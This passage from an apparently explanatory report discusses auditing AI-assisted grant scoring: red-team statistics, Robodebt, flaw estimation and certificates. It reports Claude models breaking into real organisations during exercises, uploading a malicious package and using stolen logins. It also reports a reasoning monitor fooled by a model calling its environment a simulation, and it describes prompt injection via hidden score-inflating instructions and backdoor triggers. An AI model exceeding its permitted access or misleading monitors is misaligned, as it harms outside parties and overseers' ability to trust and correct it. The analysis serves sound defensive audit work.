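The agency could run the test as a rehearsal on past applications, randomly assigning reviewers to see no AI score, a sound one, or one that the auditor has deliberately inflated. If 6 of 50 reviewers recommend a weak proposal without a score and 20 of 50 do so with an inflated one, the inflated score has raised the error rate from 12% to 40%. Counting how often a panel agrees with the model would not reveal this, because a panel should agree with the model when it is right.

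An agency can use the same rehearsal to compare remedies, such as having reviewers record their own score before they see the model's. Wilson and colleagues found that people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. How an agency prepares its reviewers can therefore make some difference, though a test about race would not obviously help with an inflated grant score.

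### Harmful behaviour without an attacker

A threat model that lists only attackers will miss harm that a system causes while carrying out the task its owners gave it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, 15 systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

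Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. It had never tested the models with an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

An auditor can check isolation directly by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. The model's behaviour is much harder to examine, which is a common reason audits leave it out. Anthropic describes designing tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

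A model that only returns scores and text cannot break into other systems, but an AI agent might if an agency gives it tools, for example to look up applicants' publications. An auditor could test for this by leaving a dummy password on a closed network and giving the agent a task it cannot finish within its permissions, such as confirming a paper that is behind a login page. The auditor would then record whether the agent uses the password.

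The record of an agent's actions should draw on network and account data as well as the agent's own explanations. When Anthropic tested new software that monitors a model's reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning and the software took that description as true.

### What security leaves open

A security test compares what a system did with what its owners authorised. An accuracy test compares the system's outputs with the right answers, a fairness test compares its results for different groups of people, and a legal review compares its rules with the law. A system can pass the security test and fail all the others, because its owners may have authorised a bad rule.

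Security still matters to the other tests, because if anybody can edit the scores, last month's accuracy figures are little guide to the scores the panel sees today. But protecting a rule from tampering doesn't improve the rule.

### Robodebt: harm without a breach

Australia's Robodebt scheme, a severe example, used automated data-matching to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that it was not technically an AI system, but it was a public decision system that worked largely without human checks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

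According to the inquiry's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole financial year. However, the law based each payment on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight.

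In an invented example, a woman works for half the year and earns $26,000, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. Her employer reports her period of employment as the full year. The rules cut her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
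| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Overpayment per fortnight according to the system | None, as she received no benefit | $425 |

The system would calculate that she owed 13 × $425, or $5,525, and a 10% penalty could bring this to about $6,078. In fact she owed nothing. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the system would treat her answer as support for the debt.

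Before Robodebt, department staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year by hand. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the department designed it to involve as few staff as possible. By late January 2017, income averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

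The scheme was unfair as well as inaccurate. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect the system to fall back on averaging for most people. Many had moved house and never received the letter.

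A security audit in 2016 would have found some faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, a failure of integrity, and the website occasionally went down, a failure of availability. Even if the department had fixed every such fault, the software would still have calculated the same false debts.

Legal advice, by contrast, identified the central problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

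An outside review made things worse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, investigated the scheme in 2017 and asked for the legal advice. He eventually received the 2014 warning, along with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. His April report found many technical problems but did not address whether the law allowed averaging, and it stated that the system's rules accurately reflected the legislation. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal.

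A clean security audit could serve the same purpose for a minister under pressure, even if the auditors had never looked at the law. To examine lawfulness, a reviewer needs legal expertise, the system's actual rules, all legal advice on them, including drafts, and the freedom to publish an unwelcome answer.

### How wide the audit should be

There is still a good case for keeping a security audit narrow. Security firms know how to test accounts, networks and logs, and their tests give clear results. If a tester manages to change a score, for example, the agency can repeat the steps to confirm it. No such test can settle whether a research programme should reward industrial partners. A firm that also gave its opinion on research policy and welfare law would be working outside its competence, and its broad conclusion might distract readers from superficial technical work.

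In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. They rate model audits as the most expensive because they need scarce specialists, whereas ordinary IT and security auditors can apply most of their existing skills to the surrounding systems. Anthropic's four incidents also support the case for a narrow audit done well. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and checking this is routine security work.

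The case for a wider audit is that failures cross the boundaries between specialists. A hidden instruction that adds nine points to a proposal's score changes a funding decision only if the panel accepts the score. If a security firm tests the instruction but nobody tests the panel, the agency doesn't know whether the attack works. Gomez and colleagues think that an audit covering all three levels would reduce such gaps, but at the highest total cost. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern companies that develop advanced models. The argument applies at least as well to an agency that builds its system from parts made by others.

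The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also favoured broad audits. It recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use. It also wanted departments to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a legal framework for automated decisions (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023).

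A grant agency is probably best served by a narrow security audit that also reviews the history of rubric changes and tests the panel. Both additions belong with security because they help determine whether a false score becomes a funding decision. The coverage table would have a column for the programme's owner and a row for the panel. The agency should separately commission statisticians, subject experts and lawyers to assess accuracy, fairness and lawfulness. It also needs someone to organise tests that no single specialist would run, such as sending a manipulated application through the whole system to a panel that has not been warned.

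## What a test with few findings shows, and for how long

Suppose the grant agency commissions all these tests and they find almost nothing. The testers did not get into the servers, the hidden instructions did not raise a proposal's score above the funding cutoff, and the panel spotted the inflated scores. This evidence supports a narrower claim than that the system is secure. The agency can partly quantify that narrower claim, but it starts to go out of date when anyone changes the system.

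### Why tests can show insecurity but never security

Herley (2016) observes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but the absence of one doesn't show that the system is secure, because a break-in may still happen. A claim that a system is secure covers the future with no end date, so no period of trouble-free use can confirm it.

Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't show that the password is safe, nor does it refute someone who insists that an attacker will guess it one day, because that person can always reply that it hasn't happened yet.

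No observation can refute the claim that a control is necessary for security. Refuting it would take a system that lacks the control and is secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. The list of recommended controls therefore grows with new attacks and is never shortened by observation. Herley gives the example of advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and strong random passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi to follow it. An agency that receives 60 audit recommendations, all marked essential, has a similar problem, because nothing in the list helps it choose the ten it can afford.

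An auditor can avoid part of the difficulty by defining security as meeting a list of goals, such as resisting the attacks in a coverage table. A test can confirm that the system met those goals on the day of the test. But an agency that met every goal may still be harmed by an attack that isn't on the list.

### What a mathematical proof guarantees

Engineers can prove security properties of some software. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried, so proofs might seem to solve Herley's problem.

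*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) explains why attackers still break systems with correct proofs. A proof shows that a model of the system has certain properties if certain assumptions are true. An attacker can exploit a detail that the model leaves out. One example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof showed that the core keeps programs from reading data they have no right to. Four years later, researchers published Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program. The proof contained no mistake, but its model did not include running time.

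Sometimes nobody thinks to state the property that matters. In 2018, Google released a tool for cropping pictures on Android phones. Five years later, researchers discovered that the tool left the removed part in the file, so a person who had cropped out a credit card number might still have sent it. A grant agency that blacks out reviewers' names in a PDF could easily leave the names in the file too.

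The assumptions behind a security proof can also fail in practice. Böhme describes a study of two enclave designs for small devices, both with security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions in the proofs and found a way to exploit every one. Bicakci's grant system would use different and much larger processors, but it also relies on an enclave, so an auditor should ask the supplier for the assumptions behind any proof it cites.

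Mathematics cannot show whether a model fits the real system. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the example of the formula for how fast objects fall in a vacuum. In air, the formula works well for a brick and badly for a feather, and only observation can show which objects it suits. A system with a proof therefore still needs testing. Böhme nevertheless counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built, and recommends attacking such systems to find where the model is wrong, then correcting the model and repeating the proof.

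### Claims that a test can refute

One reply to Herley is that few people need to know whether a system is absolutely secure. A buyer may only need to know whether one product resists a particular attack better than another, or how much an attack would cost. Tests can answer such questions, and Herley accepts much of this reply. The claim that a control is enough to stop a certain attack is testable, because one successful attack refutes it.

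Someone who claims that a control improves security can make the claim testable by saying when the control should make a visible difference. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks. A fair test of lifeboats therefore has to involve sinking ships, and a fair test of an intake filter has to use hostile applications. The agency could submit the same 200 hostile applications with the filter on and off. If 60 of them gain points with the filter off and 58 with it on, the filter does almost nothing against those attacks.

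*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends this kind of comparison and a cautious way to report it. The evaluator compares the highest plausible failure rate with the control on against the lowest plausible rate with it off. A control that still shows a benefit in this comparison is probably useful.

The cost of an attack is harder to measure, but prices give some indication. Böhme suggests treating a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a flaw, as an economic guarantee. If a company offers $50,000 and nobody claims it, finding a flaw presumably costs more than that. Prices for attack software can also help. Two brokers paid up to $2.5–3 million for a complete method of breaking into a phone. When a third offered $20 million, a senior Google security manager took it as a sign that phones had become harder to attack.

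A grant agency could offer £5,000 to anyone who gets a worthless application above the funding cutoff on a test copy of its system. If nobody claims the money in six months, that is evidence of security only if capable people knew about the offer and tried. Böhme warns that a system may look secure because nobody has had a reason to attack it. The reward also has to be large enough compared with what an attacker could gain, so £5,000 is a weak test of a programme that awards grants of £500,000.

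### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers submit 300 hostile applications and none crosses the funding line. The success rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A standard calculation gives an upper limit on the true rate.

Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

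(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. With 300 clean attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The exact formula in *R-BED* gives nearly the same answer. By that formula, an auditor needs 29 clean attempts to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

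The bound means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test of this size would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. It also does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, since that probability would also depend on what the agency had reason to believe before the test.

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single funding round with 5,000 applicants would have 100 attempts if one applicant in fifty cheated.

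Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's estimate of a system's failure rate. Suppose an agency thinks its system is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time. By Kaur's formula, 520 attempts without a failure would cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would cut it only to about 44%. A test with a few hundred attempts can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. This is a serious limit if one rare failure could expose every application in the database.

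### When the attacker chooses the input

The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Tests with hostile applications often break both assumptions.

Testers commonly write a few instructions and paste each into many documents. Suppose they made the 300 applications by pasting each of 10 instructions into 30 proposals, and that success depends entirely on the instruction's wording. They have then made only 10 independent attempts, and the exact upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

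The second assumption fails because attackers don't pick their inputs at random. If one wording in 10,000 fools the model every time, testers who try 300 random wordings have a 3% chance of finding one that does. When they find none, they report a success rate of at most 1%, which is correct for random wordings. But an attacker who keeps revising failed attempts until one works can then use that wording in every application and succeed every time. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues show this danger is real.

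An attack may also have several stages. Suppose an applicant has to get hidden text past the intake software, make the model raise the score, and get the result past the panel, and suppose each stage works one time in five. A tester who starts again after every failure will succeed in 1 of 125 attempts on average. An attacker who can practise each stage separately needs only about five tries for each, or 15 in all. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore concludes that a clean test bounds the risk from a whole campaign only if the tester also models how much each failure sets the attacker back. The risk is much lower if a failed attempt gets the applicant banned than if the applicant can try again without consequences.

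Auditors can estimate the real danger more closely by counting whole campaigns, each run by a separate team with, say, two weeks and full knowledge of the defences. Few agencies can afford many campaigns. If three are run and all fail, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 63%, which seems too high to be useful.

Kaur's method shows why even one failed campaign can be worth paying for. If a team would break into 90% of weak systems but only 10% of strong ones, one failed campaign cuts the probability that the system is weak from 50% to 10%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence about whether a failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the team would also break into 90% of strong systems, its failure doesn't help distinguish weak systems from strong ones.

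Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and an agency won't know the real ones for its testers. It can estimate them roughly by first having the team attack an undefended copy of the system, as it would with an automated attack.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Testers usually find something, and the agency then wants to know how much they missed. If two testers examine the same system without sharing notes, the agency can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch suggests what share of the whole population they caught the first time.

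Suppose the first tester finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second tester found 10 of the first tester's 20, which suggests that the second tester finds about half of all flaws. If 15 is half, the total is 30. As a formula:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the testers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five of the estimated 30 remain unfound. A correction for small numbers, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) attributes to Chapman, gives a total of 29.5. Both estimates are rough because there are so few flaws. The usual standard error is about 3.4, so there could be anywhere from zero to about eleven flaws remaining.

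The same paper traces the method's history in software. Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but nobody knew how many defects those documents had. Briand and colleagues later put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four documents so they could compare the estimates with the actual numbers.

The estimate is too low if both testers tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the system has 40 flaws, and one tester finds 20 and the other 15. If they work independently, they should have about 20 × 15 / 40 = 7.5 in common. If both start with the same scanner, they will both report the flaws that it detects easily, and the overlap might rise to 10. The formula then gives a total of 30. Since the testers have found 25 different flaws, the agency believes that five remain when there are really 15.

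Shared blind spots are even worse. If neither tester has an account on the panel's review site, the estimate will be the same whether the site has three flaws that only panel members can reach or thirty. Automated tools have blind spots too. Böhme describes Suricata, an intrusion detection program that developers had tested for years with software that feeds it random inputs. A person reading the code then found a one-line error that could have let an attacker crash the program.

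The estimate can also be too high. If one tester takes the servers and the other takes the model, they will have few findings in common. With an overlap of 3, the same totals would suggest 100 flaws. The agency should therefore give both testers the whole system and choose people from different firms who use different tools.

It may also be unclear whether two findings are the same flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this as one reason why capture-recapture doesn't work for tests with random inputs, since two crashes may have one cause or two. The same problem arises with prompt injection. If one tester fools the model with a fake message from the programme director and the other with a fake message from the minister, the agency could reasonably count one flaw or two, and its choice changes the estimate.

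Even a correct count of defects is a poor measure of danger. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that ten defects behind an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Repairs can also expose flaws that were previously unreachable. If every LaTeX file crashes the intake software, nobody can test what the model does with LaTeX until someone fixes the crash.

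*STADS* (2018) uses a method from ecology to estimate the chance that the next random test will reveal a new behaviour. The estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 random files produce five such behaviours, the next file has about a 0.5% chance of revealing a new one. The estimate applies only to inputs that the testing tool can generate. A tool that never alters fonts will never find an instruction hidden in a font, however low the estimate is.

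The agency can avoid some of this guesswork by planting flaws itself. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions this as a way to measure how many flaws security testers find. If the agency plants 10 harmless flaws in a test copy and the testers find 6, they probably also miss a good share of the real ones. The result is reliable only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones.

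### How many known flaws a reviewer finds

An experiment published in 2013 measured how well individual reviewers find security flaws. The researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application that had seven known flaws. The flaws were of three common kinds, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. None of the developers found all seven.

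More experienced developers were not necessarily better at the task, so an agency can't rely on experience when choosing a reviewer. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may come from a thorough reviewer or from one who reports everything that looks odd, and a short list may come from a cautious reviewer.

The experiment is old and involved a single small program, and reviewers now have much better tools, including language models. But its main lesson still holds for a larger system, where each reviewer has far more code to read. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, three independent reviewers would miss one flaw in eight on average, and reviewers who make similar mistakes would miss more.

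Telling reviewers what to look for helps, but not always enough. In another experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They found the flaw more easily when they could see how an attack might work. Many who missed it at first found it after being warned that it existed, but 60 participants still could not. An auditor should therefore give code reviewers the threat model before they start, and should not treat one person's clean review as strong evidence that the code is secure.

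### Why a result goes out of date

Every result so far applies only to the system the testers examined. If the agency replaces the model, the result of the 300 clean attempts may not hold for the new one. An agency that ran 150 clean attempts before an update and 150 after it can't combine them to claim an upper bound of 1%. Each version has only 150 attempts, which give an upper bound of 2%.

Smaller changes can matter just as much. An official might add a helpful-looking sentence to the model's instructions, such as one telling it to consider any notes to the assessor. Applicants could then put orders in a note, and the agency's own instructions would allow the model to follow them. Somebody might also add a passage to the reference store that contradicts the eligibility rules.

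New permissions can create new routes for attack. Suppose the audited model could only return scores, and the agency later lets it look up applicants' publications online. Any web page the model reads becomes an input, and applicants can edit their own pages after the deadline. The original tests of uploaded files would not have covered this route.

The result can also become outdated when nobody changes the system, because researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in software that the agency already uses. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year in the CVE list, the public register of such flaws, by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

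Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. An auditor who compared the agency's packages with the register on 30 June would have missed more than 20,000 flaws that became public over the next two months. Most would have concerned software that the agency doesn't use, but only another check could confirm that.

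These totals exaggerate the growth in danger. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, the register grew partly because more organisations can now add entries to it. Attackers also use only a small fraction of the flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, which would be roughly 1,400 of its total. Google counted only 141 exploited flaws from January to August, up from 127 in all of 2025, so it evidently counts exploitation differently from VulnCheck. An agency with few staff can start with flaws that attackers already use and that affect its exposed or important systems, as Abdullahi (2026) recommends in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.

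The agency can't leave this work until the next annual audit. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study software updates and work out how to exploit the flaws that the updates fix. An agency that is slow to install an update may therefore face an attack based on it. The register also won't list every new danger. For example, a new way of hiding instructions in a document may never get an entry, because it isn't a flaw in any one product.

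### Validity conditions and retests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit conclusion should state its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the conclusion to keep applying. One such condition might be that the company still uses the same model version and safety settings. If a condition fails, the conclusion should automatically lose its status or carry a warning until someone has reviewed the change. Certification in information security and aviation already works somewhat like this.

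Brundage and colleagues wrote for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but a grant agency can use the same method. Its conditions might look like this:

| Condition | What would break it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider runs the model version and filters that the auditor tested | An update to either | Prompt injection, with attacks adapted to the new version |
| The rubric and instructions match the hashes in the audit | A new or reworded criterion | Attacks aimed at the new wording, and leaks of the rubric |
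| The reference store holds only approved passages | An added or edited passage | The passage's source and its effect on scores |
| Only the listed people and programs can change scores or fetch outside data | A new account, tool or permission | What the new access allows, alone and combined with existing access |
| The installed packages have no known flaw that an attacker can reach | A newly published flaw | Whether attackers can reach it, and then whether the fix works |

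Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each condition as often as it is likely to change. An auditor might examine slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as settings and the behaviour of a model that the agency reaches over the internet. The company should also warn its auditor about planned changes, which takes less work than having the auditor discover them.

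A retest doesn't have to repeat the whole audit. If the agency adds one passage to the reference store, it doesn't need to test its backups again. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. An agency that had to pay for a full audit after every small edit would soon stop reporting edits.

Deciding how large a change should trigger a retest is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for AI systems, whereas financial auditors have established ways to decide which errors are large enough to matter. The agency will have to set its own threshold, and should do so before the funding round opens. It might decide to retest after any new model version or a two-point shift in the average score of its daily reference set. If it waits until the scores have moved and the panel is about to meet, it will be tempted to decide that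 the shift is too small to matter.

### What monitoring misses

Continuous monitoring can reveal changes sooner, but it detects only what someone has set it up to measure. Brundage and colleagues admit that changes in an AI system's behaviour may be subtle or gradual. Suppose the agency's software raises an alarm when the average score of the reference set moves by two points from one day to the next. A drift of a tenth of a point a day would never set it off, although after 40 days the scores would be four points away from those the auditor saw. Comparing each day's scores with those from the day of the audit would catch this kind of drift.

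A backdoor is harder to catch, because results on the reference set will look normal unless one of its applications happens to contain the trigger phrase. Monitoring software also can't distinguish an honest change to the rubric from one a programme officer made as a favour to a friend.

Other changes happen outside the system. A hosting company may get a new owner, a panel member may start a business with an applicant, or someone may publish a better way to attack the model. None of these changes a hash, setting or reference score, so an audit conclusion needs an end date as well as a list of conditions. Brundage and colleagues allow for time-limited validity, and a grant agency could reasonably have each conclusion expire before the next funding round opens, so that somebody has to review the list of attackers before new applications arrive.

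## Certificates, legal duties and the independence of auditors

A grant agency cannot run every test itself, and its suppliers often offer a certificate instead. To judge how far to rely on the certificate, the agency has to find out what the auditor examined, over what period, and who chose and paid the auditor. Some laws require security measures, but few require an outsider to check them.

### What the common certificates cover

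| Document | What the auditor examines | Who does the work | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | A company's description of its service, and the design of its controls | A licensed accountant | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same, and whether the controls worked | A licensed accountant | A past period, often three to twelve months |
| ISO 27001 certificate | How an organisation manages information security | A certification body | Three years, with a check each year |
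| ISO 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body | Three years, with a check each year |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The controls and tested behaviour of an AI agent | The standard's owner and an audit firm | One year, with new tests each quarter |

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria for the accountant's opinion in a SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that the opinion can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add. Many suppliers leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, so a grant agency should ask about it.

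A SOC 2 report can also leave out companies that the supplier depends on. If a scoring tool sends applications to an outside model provider, the supplier may "carve out" that provider, and the accountant then examines only how the supplier monitors it. The report usually lists controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as approving changes to the rubric, but the accountant does not check whether the agency operates them.

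A report also covers only a set period, so one for January to September does not cover October, the month of the second LiteLLM attack. Suppliers often fill such gaps with their own letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor checks it.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers how an organisation assesses security risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. The organisation records which of 93 reference controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest. The certifier checks that this process works and examines a sample of the controls, but does not normally test the product by attacking it. The certificate may cover only one office or department.

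ISO 42001 takes the same approach to AI. For instance, the organisation has to assess how its AI could affect people and society. The certifier checks that it does so properly, but does not measure how often a hidden instruction changes a score.

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also deals in insurance. It is the only document in the table that routinely involves attacks on the AI itself. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an audit firm gathers evidence about the controls. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first firm authorised to do this work. According to Sensiba, another firm that sells these audits, AIUC also accredits the audit firms, partly by watching them carry out an audit. ISO certifiers, by contrast, usually get their accreditation from a national body that does not own the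 standard.

Suppose a supplier's grant-scoring tool adds nine points to any application that contains a certain hidden sentence. The supplier could legitimately hold a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report and both ISO certificates, because none of them requires anyone to test the tool with such an application. AIUC-1 testing is the most likely to expose the flaw, but the testers would examine the supplier's product without the agency's rubric, reference store or panel. A model that only returns scores also may not count as an agent under that standard.

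Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* also argues that SOC reports were never meant to validate an AI system's accuracy, governance or bias. The firm instead offers an "agreed-upon procedures" report, in which an accountant carries out checks the client has agreed to and reports the results without an overall opinion. This could suit an agency that knows exactly what it wants to check. But a supplier that picks the checks can leave out the ones it expects to fail.

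### SOC 2's draft AI criteria

SOC 2 has no AI-specific criteria in force, but the AICPA has proposed some. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the AI subjects in the October draft: governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated output, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although accountants may adopt them earlier.

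A Type 2 engagement that starts in January 2028 and covers six months might not produce a report until the second half of that year. Until then, an agency can't assume that a supplier's SOC 2 auditor considered prompt injection.

It may not be able to assume so afterwards either. The additions are "points of focus", which illustrate what a criterion means. Under the present rules, an accountant doesn't have to assess whether a company has addressed each one. A supplier could meet a general criterion on managing risk through other controls, even if nobody had sent its model a hostile document.

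In November, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that the AICPA is also revising its criteria for how a company describes its system in the report. This description determines what the accountant examines. If it doesn't mention that a language model scores the applications, the AI criteria may have nothing to apply to.

### The AICPA and AIUC offering

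In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. A customer would get an accountant's opinion on the company's controls and quarterly technical tests of its AI agent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, describes it as a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027.

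Combining a SOC 2 audit with a test of the AI agent is sensible, because SOC 2 lacks technical tests of the AI and testing the agent in isolation can miss a departed employee's still-active account. But calling the combination "comprehensive" goes too far for a decision-support system, because neither examines whether a panel defers to a faulty score or whether the rubric is lawful.

The accounting firm KPMG obtained the AIUC-1 certificate in August 2026 for an agentic platform called aIQ Capture. CFO Dive reports that the platform went through more than 900 tests, covering hallucinations, prompt injection and other scenarios, with no critical or major vulnerabilities. If 225 of those tests were independent prompt injections and none succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3/225, or about 1.3%, and only for attacks like those tested. The real bound could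 be higher, since the reported result doesn't rule out minor vulnerabilities.

AIUC has several interests in the certification because it owns the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificate. KPMG, which holds the certificate, announced that it would also join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the standard, so it will be able to influence the standard's future requirements.

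AIUC's insurance business could make it stricter. An insurer that covers an agent loses money when the agent fails, so it has a reason to test the agent properly. That incentive is weaker for grants, because a manipulated ranking usually harms an honest applicant who narrowly missed the funding line, never finds out, and is therefore unlikely to make a claim.

### Legal duties on deployed systems

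Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must deal with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements match most of the model tests a grant agency needs.

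In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Research funding is not on the list, so Article 15 would probably not apply to Bicakci's grant system. The list does include tools for recruiting staff, and tools that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits or must repay them. Robodebt pursued people for repayments, but Article 15 might well not have applied to its averaging rule, because the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

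For systems it does cover, the duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An agency that builds a benefits tool around a rented model can become a provider. An agency that buys a finished tool is a deployer and has different duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

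Compliance with Article 15 does not normally involve an independent audit. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems and declare them compliant. The words "unauthorised third parties" also leave a gap, because a programme head who rewrites the rubric to favour one university is neither unauthorised nor a third party. Other parts of the Act, or ordinary administrative law, would have to cover her conduct.

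Several other rules already reach decision-support systems:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Must anyone independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 (EU) | Organisations that handle personal data | Security suited to the risk, with regular testing | No |
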